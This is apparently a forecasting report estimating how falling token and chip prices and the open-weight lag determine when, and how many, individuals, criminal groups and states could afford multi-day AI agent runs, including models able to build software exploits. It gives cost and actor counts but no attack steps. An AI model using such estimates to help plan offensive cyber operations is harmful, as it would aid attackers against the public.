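Epoch AI argued in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing faster than the capacity to produce them. Later figures in its *Data Insights* broadly fit this view. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during the surge of 2023. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Within OpenAI, the value of researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month.

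When rents are rising, growth in spending overstates growth in use. SemiAnalysis argues that if AI tools return 5 to 10 times what they cost, rents can rise a long way before customers cut back. It expected rents to keep rising, but it helps arrange rentals and so has an interest in the market.

Some recent reports point in the other direction. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who believe some AI start-ups rented too much. CFi.CN attributes a small drop in short-term rents to a one-off regulatory change and finds overall rents stable. But it also notes that growth in token use may be slowing and that chipmakers could soon deliver more chips than data centres can install.

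CFi.CN also reports that cloud companies now recover the price of a chip in about nine months, close to the eight months calculated earlier for a B300 server. Rents at that level are far above the long-run cost of owning the hardware, so they could fall sharply if supply caught up. They could also rise again if it didn't.

Token prices have not followed rents closely. Moonshot AI charged a third less for K3.1 Pro in October 2026 than it had for K3 in July, while rents were rising. CFi.CN reports the same pattern across the market. Providers can absorb higher rents for a while by using their chips more efficiently or accepting lower margins, but they cannot keep cutting margins indefinitely.

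### Why more capacity does not mean lower prices

The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, according to a November 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. Most of that growth came from having more chips. The total computing power of installed chips grew 2.6 times over the same year. Adding chips increases capacity without making each agent cheaper to run, so the estimate does not mean that agents became 4.6 times cheaper.

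Each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work (4.6 divided by 2.6). Newer systems also benefit agents in ways that a count of calculations doesn't measure. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations need a lot of memory to store context, and that servers have to move this context quickly so agents can reuse it.

If computing power per dollar also improved by its usual 30%, the provider's cost of serving an agent would have fallen by a factor of about 2.3. The price per token falls by less, because chips are scarce and their owners can keep much of the saving by charging higher rents.

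### Turning a trend into a forecast

A forecaster first has to choose whether to hold constant the capability or the actor's position relative to the frontier. This choice affects the forecast more than any other because it determines both the direction and the speed of the trend.

| What the forecast needs | Suitable series | Yearly change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability, hosted run | Gundlach and colleagues, all models | Falls 5 to 10 times |
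| Fixed capability, private run | Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only, with a separate assumption about rents | Falls about 3 times before any change in rents |
| Best model, fixed number of tokens | Du, flagship tier | Little or no trend |
| Best model, as many tokens as it can use | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | Rises 3 to 18 times |

Du's economy and mid tiers suit other purposes, such as estimating what a business will pay for each future year's typical models. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* gives a daily average of token prices across providers, which is useful for tracking the market between forecasts. Like Du's tiers, it does not hold capability fixed.

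The fall of 5 to 10 times already includes cheaper chips and thinner margins. Multiplying it by a further 1.4 each year for hardware would make the forecast cost too low by a factor of about two after two years and more than five after five. Longer time horizons create a similar risk. A better model completes more of its runs, but the falling cost of a fixed score already reflects better models, so a forecast that applies the full price trend and also raises the success rate counts some of the same progress twice. It is safer to hold the success rate constant along the price trend, or to choose a specific future model and estimate both its price and success rate.

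Some costs hardly fall. The hosted run needs a cloud server at about $7, so its projected cost after *t* years is

c(t) = $7 + $505 / gᵗ

where *g* is the yearly fall. The slow case below uses *g* = 2, a little under the bottom of the 90% interval for GPQA-Diamond and close to Du's rates.

| Yearly fall | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $512 | $260 | $133 |
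| 5 times | $512 | $108 | $27 |
| 10 times | $512 | $58 | $12 |

By the end of 2028, the server accounts for more than half of the cost in the fastest case. An agent that made 25,000 paid web searches would have a minimum cost of about $107 instead of $7, and the choice between 5 and 10 would make little difference.

Human labour sets a much higher floor. With five hours of specialist checking per attempt, the earlier example cost $8,840 per success. If token prices fell fivefold, that figure would drop only to about $5,600, and with free tokens it would still be $4,800.

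Suppose algorithms improve threefold in a year and the price of computing power rises or falls by a factor of 1.4, depending on rents. The private run, which now requires a three-day rental of eight B300s for $6,250, would cost $1,500 to $2,900 by December 2027.

The cost could also fall in one large step. If models that fit on a gaming card stay 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, one of them should match K3 by mid-2027. Running it for three days on a rented card would cost about $10, a fall of more than 600-fold. This is much larger than Gundlach and colleagues' estimate because their prices come from servers that many customers share. A single private agent leaves most of a large server idle, whereas a gaming card has far less capacity to leave unused. The lag may be longer for multi-day work, so a forecast can treat the arrival of such a model as a separate scenario with its own date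 and probability.

Gundlach and colleagues' data cover only 20 months. Their intervals reflect uncertainty about the average trend in that period, but not about whether the trend will continue, so the range for any forecast beyond about 2028 should widen faster than the formula implies.

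## Finding when a capability becomes downloadable

Falling prices help someone planning a private run only after an open-weight model can do the task. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model first being able to do a task and an open-weight model being able to do it. Estimates published in 2026 range from about two months to ten.

### Matching models by score

To measure the lag, researchers take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract the release dates:

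lag = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model to match its score

For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026, and scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on November 18, 2025, and scored 153.5. The lag was 153 days, or about five months.

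Because the closed frontier rises in jumps, a small difference in score can change the measured lag a lot. GLM-5.1, which Z.ai released two weeks before Kimi K2.6, scored 149.9. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, so GLM-5.1's lag was eight months. The 1.7-point difference between the two open models, well within the index's margin of error, changed the lag by three months. Averages over several releases are steadier, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives one for the period since January 2026.

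The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. On that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot AI released Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed.

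A gap measured in points can widen faster. Willison reported in October that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' separate Intelligence Index, three points below the best closed model. By December it trailed by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Stronger closed models had come out in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests between versions.

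### Public and private tests

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures how long open models took to pass each score threshold after a closed model first passed it. The thresholds are usually five percentage points apart. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot download.

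The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train on public test questions or on similar tasks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can raise a public score by building training environments that closely resemble the test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

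The private benchmarks may exaggerate the lag, however. OpenAI funded one of them, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems, which could inflate its models' scores. Testers also often run open models through outside hosts to keep the questions private, and some hosts serve the models slightly badly, which could lower their scores. But *How far behind are open models?* speculates that the lag on real work is even longer, because large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

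### Effort spent on each model

A model's score also depends on how hard the tester tries to get the best from it. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when researchers reran its failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens. The paper estimates that the time horizons of recent models double every 5.7 months, so the larger budget raised the score as much as about ten months of progress would. It also estimates that GLM-5, an open-weight model, is 5.7 months behind. A tester who gave one model a much larger budget than the other could therefore create or hide a lag of that size.

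AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models it tested, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Someone with a private copy can spend months improving the harness or training the model further, so an open-weight model may reach a capability some time after its release.

### Comparing the estimates

Estimates of the lag between open-weight and closed models are mostly longer for cyber tasks than for general ability. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release but significantly weaker than the best closed US models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that its successor, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The lag varies in other fields too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight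 models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index | 3 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
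| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Agent benchmarks | 4.8 to 6 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |

The general indexes are probably the least suitable guide for a multi-day run, because they mix long tasks with many short questions. Four to seven months is a reasonable central range, with three and ten months as the extremes.

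### Why the lag is longer on long tasks

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. On one of AISI's simulated networks, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

Part of the explanation is that errors compound. A short test can hardly distinguish a model that completes 99% of steps correctly from one that completes 98%, but on a 100-step task the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 13%.

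Compounding errors alone widen the gap in scores between open and closed models on long tasks, but not the gap in months. An open model that was exactly as reliable at every step as a four-month-old closed model would match it on long tasks too. But short tests miss small differences in reliability, so an open model can score as well on them as a newer closed model that is more reliable and does better on long tasks.

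Differences in training may also help closed models stay ahead of downloadable ones on long tasks. Training models on these tasks is expensive, and the results are hard to grade. Developers with many paying customers can see where their models fail in real work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training models directly on user feedback.

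The evidence for a longer lag is still limited. AISI has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks and treats the network results as weaker evidence. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, and AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

METR's time horizons would be the natural measure of how far open-weight models lag, but METR has tested few recent ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data. A reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?* suggests a longer lag. METR gave Moonshot AI's November 2025 model a horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was eight months older.

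The lag affects how much a finished task costs as well as when a downloadable model can do it. The 16-hour horizon in the worked example assumed a lag of just under five months. With the same frontier and doubling time, a three-month lag implies a horizon of 22 hours, and a seven-month lag implies 10 hours. Assuming a constant failure rate, the hosted cost per success for the 48-hour task would be about $2,200 with the three-month lag and $12,400 with the seven-month lag.

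### Whether the lag is shrinking

The lag on cyber tasks has shortened from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four over roughly the same period. *How far behind are open models?* reports that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

Raschka's figures show no steady trend either. The lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on December 1, 2026.

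Cloutier and colleagues attribute the mixed results to a cycle. A closed developer finds a new approach, such as training models to reason at length, and leads until others work out how to copy it. They estimate that each cycle has been about half as long as the one before. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the current cycle, focused on agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

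Three cycles are too few to extrapolate from. In *Prediction*, Dborin used the rate at which open models were catching up to forecast that a frontier open model would come out on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind. Forecasting with a constant range of lags is safer than assuming the range will shrink.

### What could lengthen or end the lag

The lag stays short only if someone keeps publishing strong models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch AI's records list Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through a paid service. They list Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus the same way, although Alibaba has published many other Qwen models. If Moonshot AI had not published K3.1 Pro, the lag on December 3 could have been as long as 177 days, the figure for Ergo. If every leading developer stopped publishing, the lag would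 no longer be a useful measure, and private runs would be limited to the models already released.

A developer can also weaken one skill before release, as Moonshot AI says it did with K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. A model can therefore be three months behind in general but much further behind on a particular dangerous task.

Existing law does little to delay releases. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but this adds duties rather than banning release. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ operations, all below the threshold. In the United States, a voluntary White House framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the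 frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Since most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, a Chinese restriction would probably lengthen the lag more than a European or American one.

Limits on chip exports make it harder for Chinese developers to train large models. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The controls have not prevented strong releases such as DeepSeek's R1, and some chips still get through. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s in about seven months. At $40,000 each, that would be around 4,000 chips.

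Developers can also catch up through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Closed developers could slow this by selling their best models to fewer customers or blocking accounts that collect outputs in bulk. It is unclear how much this would lengthen the lag, because Cloutier and colleagues also describe rivals identifying the key advances and reproducing them independently.

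### Why developers release weights

Publishing weights helps a developer compete with better-known companies. Once an open model can do a task, it is usually much cheaper than a closed one, and Interconnects says this saving keeps open models attractive despite their "perpetual catch-up". Customers can also keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. AISI lists these among the benefits of open weights, along with safety research that requires access to the model itself.

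Downloadable models appeal to governments because they offer independence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI models use. A country that cannot train a large model can still download one and adapt it. The paper argues that restricting releases would leave such countries more dependent on foreign providers and push some users towards services with less oversight.

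Supporters also argue that open models help defenders. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help respond to a breach by OpenAI. Papadatos, of the risk organisation SaferAI, called the claim overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics within a week the way a ransomware group can.

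Most of these reasons apply to a generally capable model, whether or not it is good at hacking. Developers therefore seem likely to keep publishing general models even if they start removing particular skills. Hacking skill is difficult to remove completely, though, because finding flaws in software draws on the same abilities as writing it.

### Dating a capability from April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish on its own. Adding each lag to that date forecasts when an open-weight model would do the same.

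The last column adds the wait for a version that runs on one gaming card. Epoch AI estimates that such a version arrives 6 to 12 months after the closed model's release. That estimate already includes the open-weight lag, which Epoch AI put at about three months in general in 2025. Subtracting the lag to avoid counting it twice leaves 3 to 9 months between the first open-weight release and the version that runs on a gaming card.

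| Lag used | Downloadable | On a gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka) | July 2026 | October 2026 to April 2027 |
| 4 months (Edwards and Emberson) | August 2026 | November 2026 to May 2027 |
| 4 to 7 months (AISI) | August to November 2026 | November 2026 to August 2027 |
| 6 to 7 months (Barry) | October to November 2026 | January to August 2027 |
| 8 to 10 months (private benchmarks) | December 2026 to February 2027 | March to November 2027 |

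The forecast for the open-weight release was July 2026 to February 2027, and the actual date fell near the early end. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 had abilities similar to those of Mythos, and noted that CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. The lag was therefore at most 163 days, or 5.4 months. Lambert is less worried about open models than Anthropic is, but agrees in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos.

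Barry's figure of six to seven months looks longer, but the difference may depend partly on when the counting starts. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from October, which puts the matching closed models between late March and late April.

The lag depends even more on which date is used for the closed model. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and Claude Fable 5 did not go on public sale until June 9. GLM-5.3 arrived within 100 days of that sale. If Mythos finished training in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, the lag was up to seven months. A forecast that starts from a public release should use lags measured from public releases. If it starts from an announcement, it should allow for the extra time between announcement and public release.

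General ability spread faster than the ability to build exploits. If Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, as it had promised, Raschka's 95-day lag began on April 23, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. So an open-weight model took about three months to match one April model on a general index, and up to five and a half months to match another at building exploits.

All these lags come from capabilities that open models have already matched. A forecast for a capability that none has matched yet should allow for a longer wait, because the slowest cases are still missing from the data.

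If a model that builds exploits as well as Mythos can run on a gaming card 3 to 9 months after mid-September, that will happen between December 2026 and June 2027. Multi-day runs are more likely to become possible late in that range because they demand more of a small card than short tests do.

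## Turning a cost into a number of actors

For each class of actor, the forecast multiplies the number of members by the share whose budget covers the cost. An actor's budget is the most it would spend on the task, which is usually far less than it owns. Surveys measure income and wealth but not willingness to spend, so each count combines measured data with an assumption about budgets.

### What individuals could spend

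The world has about 5.6 billion adults. According to the World Inequality Report's *Global Economic Inequality*, an adult needs about $65,500 a year to be in the top 10% by income and about $250,300 to be in the top 1%. Adults in the bottom half earn $5,100 on average.

High incomes roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of people earning more than *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). The larger α is, the faster the number of people falls as income rises. Between the two thresholds, income rises 3.82-fold while the number of people falls tenfold, so

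α = ln 10 / ln 3.82 = 1.72

The average income of the top 10%, $159,300, implies nearly the same value, 1.70. Both fall within the 1.5 to 3 range that *Functional Forms for Tractable Economic Models* (2016) gives as the consensus for top incomes.

Suppose a person would spend a share *f* of one year's income on the task. That person can pay a cost *c* if their income is at least *c*/*f*. When *c*/*f* is above $65,500, the number of adults who can pay is

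N = 556 million × (65,500 × f / c)^1.72

| What the money buys | Cost | Adults able to pay with 1% of income | Adults able to pay with 10% of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hosted run | $505 | More than 556 million | More than 2.8 billion |
| One hosted success at the 48-hour task | $4,040 | 24 million | More than 556 million |
| One private run | $6,250 | 11 million | About 600 million |
| One private success at the 48-hour task | $50,000 | 320,000 | 17 million |

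Both shares are assumptions. One percent might suit a hobby and 10% a serious project. Raising the share from 1% to 10% has the same effect as a tenfold price cut, so the choice matters as much as a year or more of falling prices.

The table overstates what people in poor countries can pay. Its incomes are before tax and adjusted for differences in the cost of living (Andreescu, Brassac and colleagues, 2025, *World Inequality Report 2026 Technical Notes for Figures and Tables*). An income that buys $20,000 worth of goods in a poor country may be worth far less at market exchange rates, and providers charge for tokens and chips in dollars. Most people above the top thresholds live in Europe, North America and Oceania, so the error is probably smaller for rows with high costs than for rows with low costs.

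People can also spend savings. EconoTimes' *UBS Report Estimates 58 Million Adults Hold 48.4% of Global Wealth* reports that 58 million adults own more than $1 million each, while 1.62 billion, or 42.1%, own less than $10,000. These figures imply only 3.85 billion adults, probably because the UBS report covers 56 markets (Fortune, 2026). A millionaire could pay for a private run with less than 1% of their wealth, although much of it may be in a house or pension. A single hosted run would cost someone with less than $10,000 more than 5% of their wealth.

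### A lognormal distribution of budgets

For a narrower class, such as software developers, it is convenient to assume that budgets are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The share of the class that can pay *c* is then

S(c) = 1 − Φ((ln c − ln m) / σ)

where *m* is the median budget, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of budgets, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

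The worked example assumes a median of $500 and a σ of 1.5. Half of the class would therefore spend at least $500, and 95% of budgets would fall between about $26 and $9,460. Since $500 is 1% of a $50,000 income, these numbers describe a fairly well-off group, not all the world's adults.

At a price of $4,060, which is within 1% of the hosted cost per success, the natural logarithm of 4,060/500 is 2.09. Dividing by 1.5 gives a *z* of 1.40, and 8% of the bell curve lies above that point.

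| Price | *z* | Share able to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $4,060 | 1.40 | 8% |
| $1,353 (a third) | 0.66 | 25% |
| $451 (a ninth) | −0.07 | 53% |

If the price fell by two-thirds each year, these would be the shares for 2026, 2027 and 2028. The first fall would triple the number of actors, but the second would only double it.

The assumed spread matters most when few actors can afford the cost. At $4,060, the share of actors who can pay is 2% if σ is 1 and 15% if σ is 2. At $451, the share stays between 52% and 54% over the same range of σ. Halving the median from $500 to $250 would reduce the share at $4,060 to 3%, and doubling it to $1,000 would raise the share to 18%.

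Data on inequality give a rough check on σ. The World Inequality Report puts the average income of the top 10% at 31 times that of the bottom half, which implies a σ of about 1.4 if incomes are lognormal. Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality* gives a lower ratio of 18 for consumption in 2025, which corresponds to a σ of about 1.15. The assumed σ of 1.5 is slightly higher than both. Developers' incomes probably vary less than incomes worldwide, but people with equal incomes can differ greatly in how much they would commit to a project.

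The example also holds budgets constant over time. This is reasonable for most individuals, since global income per adult has grown only 1.1% a year since 1980, far more slowly than token prices have fallen. It is less reasonable for the largest organisations, because, as Pilz and colleagues note, large investors in computing have increased their spending much faster than others, which widens the spread of budgets at the top.

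### Why price falls add fewer actors over time

With a Pareto distribution, a tenfold price fall multiplies the number of actors by 10^α, which is 32 if α is 1.5, 52 if it is 1.72 and 1,000 if it is 3. This growth cannot continue for long, because the share able to pay cannot exceed 100%. If 5% of a class can already pay, the number can grow at most 20-fold.

The lognormal example shows how the effect fades.

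| Price | Share able to pay | Increase from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.1% | |
| $5,000 | 6% | 58 times |
| $500 | 50% | 8 times |
| $50 | 94% | 1.9 times |
| $5 | 99.9% | 1.07 times |

Price changes therefore affect the number of actors most when that number is still small. Few individuals can afford a private success at $50,000, so a forecast of private runs depends heavily on the price trend. When a run costs $50, further price falls barely change the number of actors, although they let each actor pay for more runs.

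The lognormal curve also fits the highest incomes poorly. *Pareto's Law of Income Distribution*, which uses data from Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, finds that a lognormal curve fits the lower 97% to 99% of people and a Pareto curve fits the rest. *Death, Taxes, and Inequality* (2024) uses the same combination and describes it as accurate enough for income data.

The choice of curve matters for large purchases. In the lognormal example, 1% of the class can pay $16,400 or more. Among 30 million people, the lognormal curve predicts that about 60 could spend $500,000 on a server with eight B300 chips. A Pareto curve that starts at the same 1%, with an α of 1.72, predicts about 840. Neither number is a measurement, but a forecaster who used only the lognormal curve could miss most of the individuals who could buy the server.

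A single curve also describes world incomes poorly. In *World personal income distribution evolution measured by purchasing power parity exchange rates* (2025), single-peaked curves fitted to incomes in 1993, 1998 and 2003 explained 72% to 74% of the variation, while a two-peaked curve explained 96% for 1988. The years differ, but a gap this large is a reason to fit rich and poor countries separately.

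### How many runs the world's chips can support

These counts treat each actor as if no one else were buying at the same time. Epoch AI estimated that the Nvidia Blackwell chips installed at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6. That would support between 5 million and 200 million agents at once if each generated 100 tokens per second. The low end assumes requests with 128,000 tokens of input, which are closer to an agent's long history than the short requests assumed for the high end.

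Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year. If the rest of the chips were equally efficient, the low estimate would rise to about 40 million agents by the end of 2026. More than 556 million adults could pay for a hosted run with 1% of their income, but fewer than one in ten of them could run an agent at the same time. If many more tried, prices would rise and some could no longer pay. The forecast therefore counts the actors who could each pay at current prices, which can be many more than could all run agents at once.

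### Companies, gangs and armed groups

Many companies already spend this much on agents. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple software engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day. At that rate, an engineer's allowance would cover the $505 reference run in less than two days and the hosted cost per success in 14 days. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, an average of about 706 million each. The reference run uses 674 million, so Meta's total would cover about 89,000 such runs. An employee who misused such an account could spend far more than they could personally afford, though the employer and the provider could both see the usage.

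Criminal gangs and armed groups do not publish accounts. Court cases reveal some of their finances, but probably mostly for groups large enough to attract a major investigation. The network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips handled enough money to buy 320 B300 servers at $500,000 each. Most of that money presumably went to suppliers, and few gangs operate on that scale.

A forecast can use a lognormal distribution for groups too, but its parameters are much less certain. The following example assumes 10,000 groups, a median budget of $20,000 and a σ of 2, none of which comes from data.

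| Purchase | Cost | Share of groups | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hosted success | $4,060 | 79% | 7,900 |
| One private success | $50,000 | 32% | 3,200 |
| A server with eight B300s | $500,000 | 5% | 540 |

On these assumptions, most groups can already pay for a successful run on a hosted model, so the number of actors depends mainly on how many groups exist. For owned hardware, the number depends far more on how budgets are distributed across groups. Better estimates of group finances would therefore improve the forecast for owned hardware more than the forecast for hosted models.

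Classes can overlap, so a developer who belongs to a gang and works for a large company could be counted in three of them. The sum of the classes is therefore a maximum unless the forecaster assigns each person to one class, based on the budget they would use.

### States and their access to chips

Any functioning state can afford one run. If a small country's intelligence service had an assumed budget of $50 million a year, a three-day private run would cost 0.0125% of it, and buying the server would cost 1%. The number of states that can afford a run is therefore close to all 193 members of the United Nations, and falling prices can hardly raise it.

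Access to chips is more unequal. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold 71% of the world's AI computing power. Most states therefore rent from foreign companies or compete with them for hardware.

Many governments and companies are trying to become less dependent. 박 (2026), in *세계 각국 소버린 AI, 엔비디아에 종속"…한국은 예외?*, reports on a survey by the market researcher Counterpoint of more than 170 national AI models in 55 countries outside the United States and China. Although more of these countries are hosting models at home, 92.4% of the models used chips from the American company Nvidia for training or for running the model. Including the United States and China, 57 countries have developers with experience of large models. That is a better starting point than the 193 UN member states for counting the states that could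 organise private runs soon, though a country can run a downloaded model without having built one.

Export controls do not rule out a single run either. According to Epoch AI, current US rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips located in other countries, subject to restrictions on the purpose and checks against sanctions lists. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Kimi K3 fits on 32 H100s, so the median estimate would be enough for about 20,000 copies if all the smuggled chips were H100s. A state under much stricter sanctions would need only one copy for a private run.

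Chips become a limit when a state wants to run thousands of agents. OpenAI used about 10,000 on the Navier–Stokes problem. At the reference run's speed, a server with eight B300s can support about four agents using Kimi K3, so 10,000 agents would need 2,500 servers, which would cost $1.25 billion at $500,000 each. Larger systems would use chips more efficiently, but few states could assemble this much hardware quickly. Chinese chips are a limited alternative for now, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

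### Models of ability and models of use

The calculation so far is a threshold model. Each actor has a maximum price, and becomes able to act when the cost falls below it. If budgets are lognormal and the cost falls by a factor *g* each year from a starting value *c₀*, the share able to pay after *t* years is

S(t) = Φ((ln m − ln c₀ + t × ln g) / σ)

With the example's values, if the cost falls threefold each year, the share of actors who can afford it rises from 8% to 25%, 53%, 79% and 94% over four years. The share follows an S-shaped curve even though no actor in the model influences another.

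Other models produce a similar curve from people copying each other. Frank Bass published the best-known one in 1969, and *Too Human to Model* (2025) mentions uses that range from Bass's own prediction of how colour television would spread to later work on renewable energy. Bass assumed that some people adopt a product independently and others imitate those who already have it:

dN/dt = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

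Here *N* is the number of adopters, *M* the number who will eventually adopt, *p* the rate of independent adoption and *q* the strength of imitation. At the start, *N* is zero, so adoption depends only on *p*. As *N* grows, imitation speeds up adoption until few people are left to adopt. A higher *p* makes growth peak earlier.

The logistic curve is the same equation with *p* set to zero:

dN/dt = q × N × (1 − N/M)

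This S-curve needs a few users at the start, because nobody adopts without someone to imitate. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) lists several other S-curves, including the Gompertz and Richards curves, which allow growth to slow at a different rate than it sped up.

The threshold model counts every actor whose budget exceeds the price of a multi-day run, whether or not they have heard of agents. This makes it the right choice for forecasting how many actors could carry out such a run. The Bass and logistic models help to estimate how many will do so by a certain date, which also depends on awareness, interest and examples to follow.

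The two can be combined by using the number able to pay as the ceiling *M* in the Bass equation. Suppose *p* is 0.03 a year and *q* is 0.4, values typical of consumer products. If there are no users in 2026 and the calculation moves forward in yearly steps, about 11% of the class would have tried a run by 2030, when 94% could pay for one. The gap of 83 percentage points represents people who could pay for a run but would not yet have tried one. Some of them might start quickly after a well-publicised success.

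### Testing the models on AI adoption

*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) is a useful test because it asked students at an elite American college when they started using generative AI for their studies. About 80% had started less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Of those users, 19.8% started in autumn 2023, 24.1% in spring 2024 and 31.2% in autumn 2024. The remaining 24.9% must have started earlier. Multiplying the running totals of these shares by 80% gives the approximate share of all students who had started by the end of each semester.

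| End of semester | Students using AI | Share of remaining non-users who started that semester |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 20% | 20% |
| Autumn 2023 | 36% | 20% |
| Spring 2024 | 55% | 30% |
| Autumn 2024 | 80% | 56% |

A threshold model based on price would not fit this case. ChatGPT was free, so nearly every student could use it from the start, yet adoption took two years. A model in which each student adopts independently of the others would not fit either, because it would keep the last column constant.

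A Bass model fitted to the first three semesters, with all students as potential users, predicts 70% for autumn 2024. A logistic curve fitted to the same semesters predicts 73%. Both are slightly too low. Imitation could explain the rise in the last column, but *Generative AI in Higher Education* notes that AI becoming more capable could also explain it. Either way, a forecast of use that keeps its parameters constant can be too low when the product is improving.

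The fitted rate of independent adoption was 0.18 a semester, many times the 0.03 a year in the consumer example. Other groups adopt technology much more slowly than these students. Computers took over 20 years to reach 80% adoption in the United States. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) calculates that companies' use of AI grew 27% a year in an EU series and 52% a year in a shorter OECD series. Those rates imply doubling times of 2.9 and 1.6 years, so companies' use is growing far more slowly than the cost of a fixed capability is falling.

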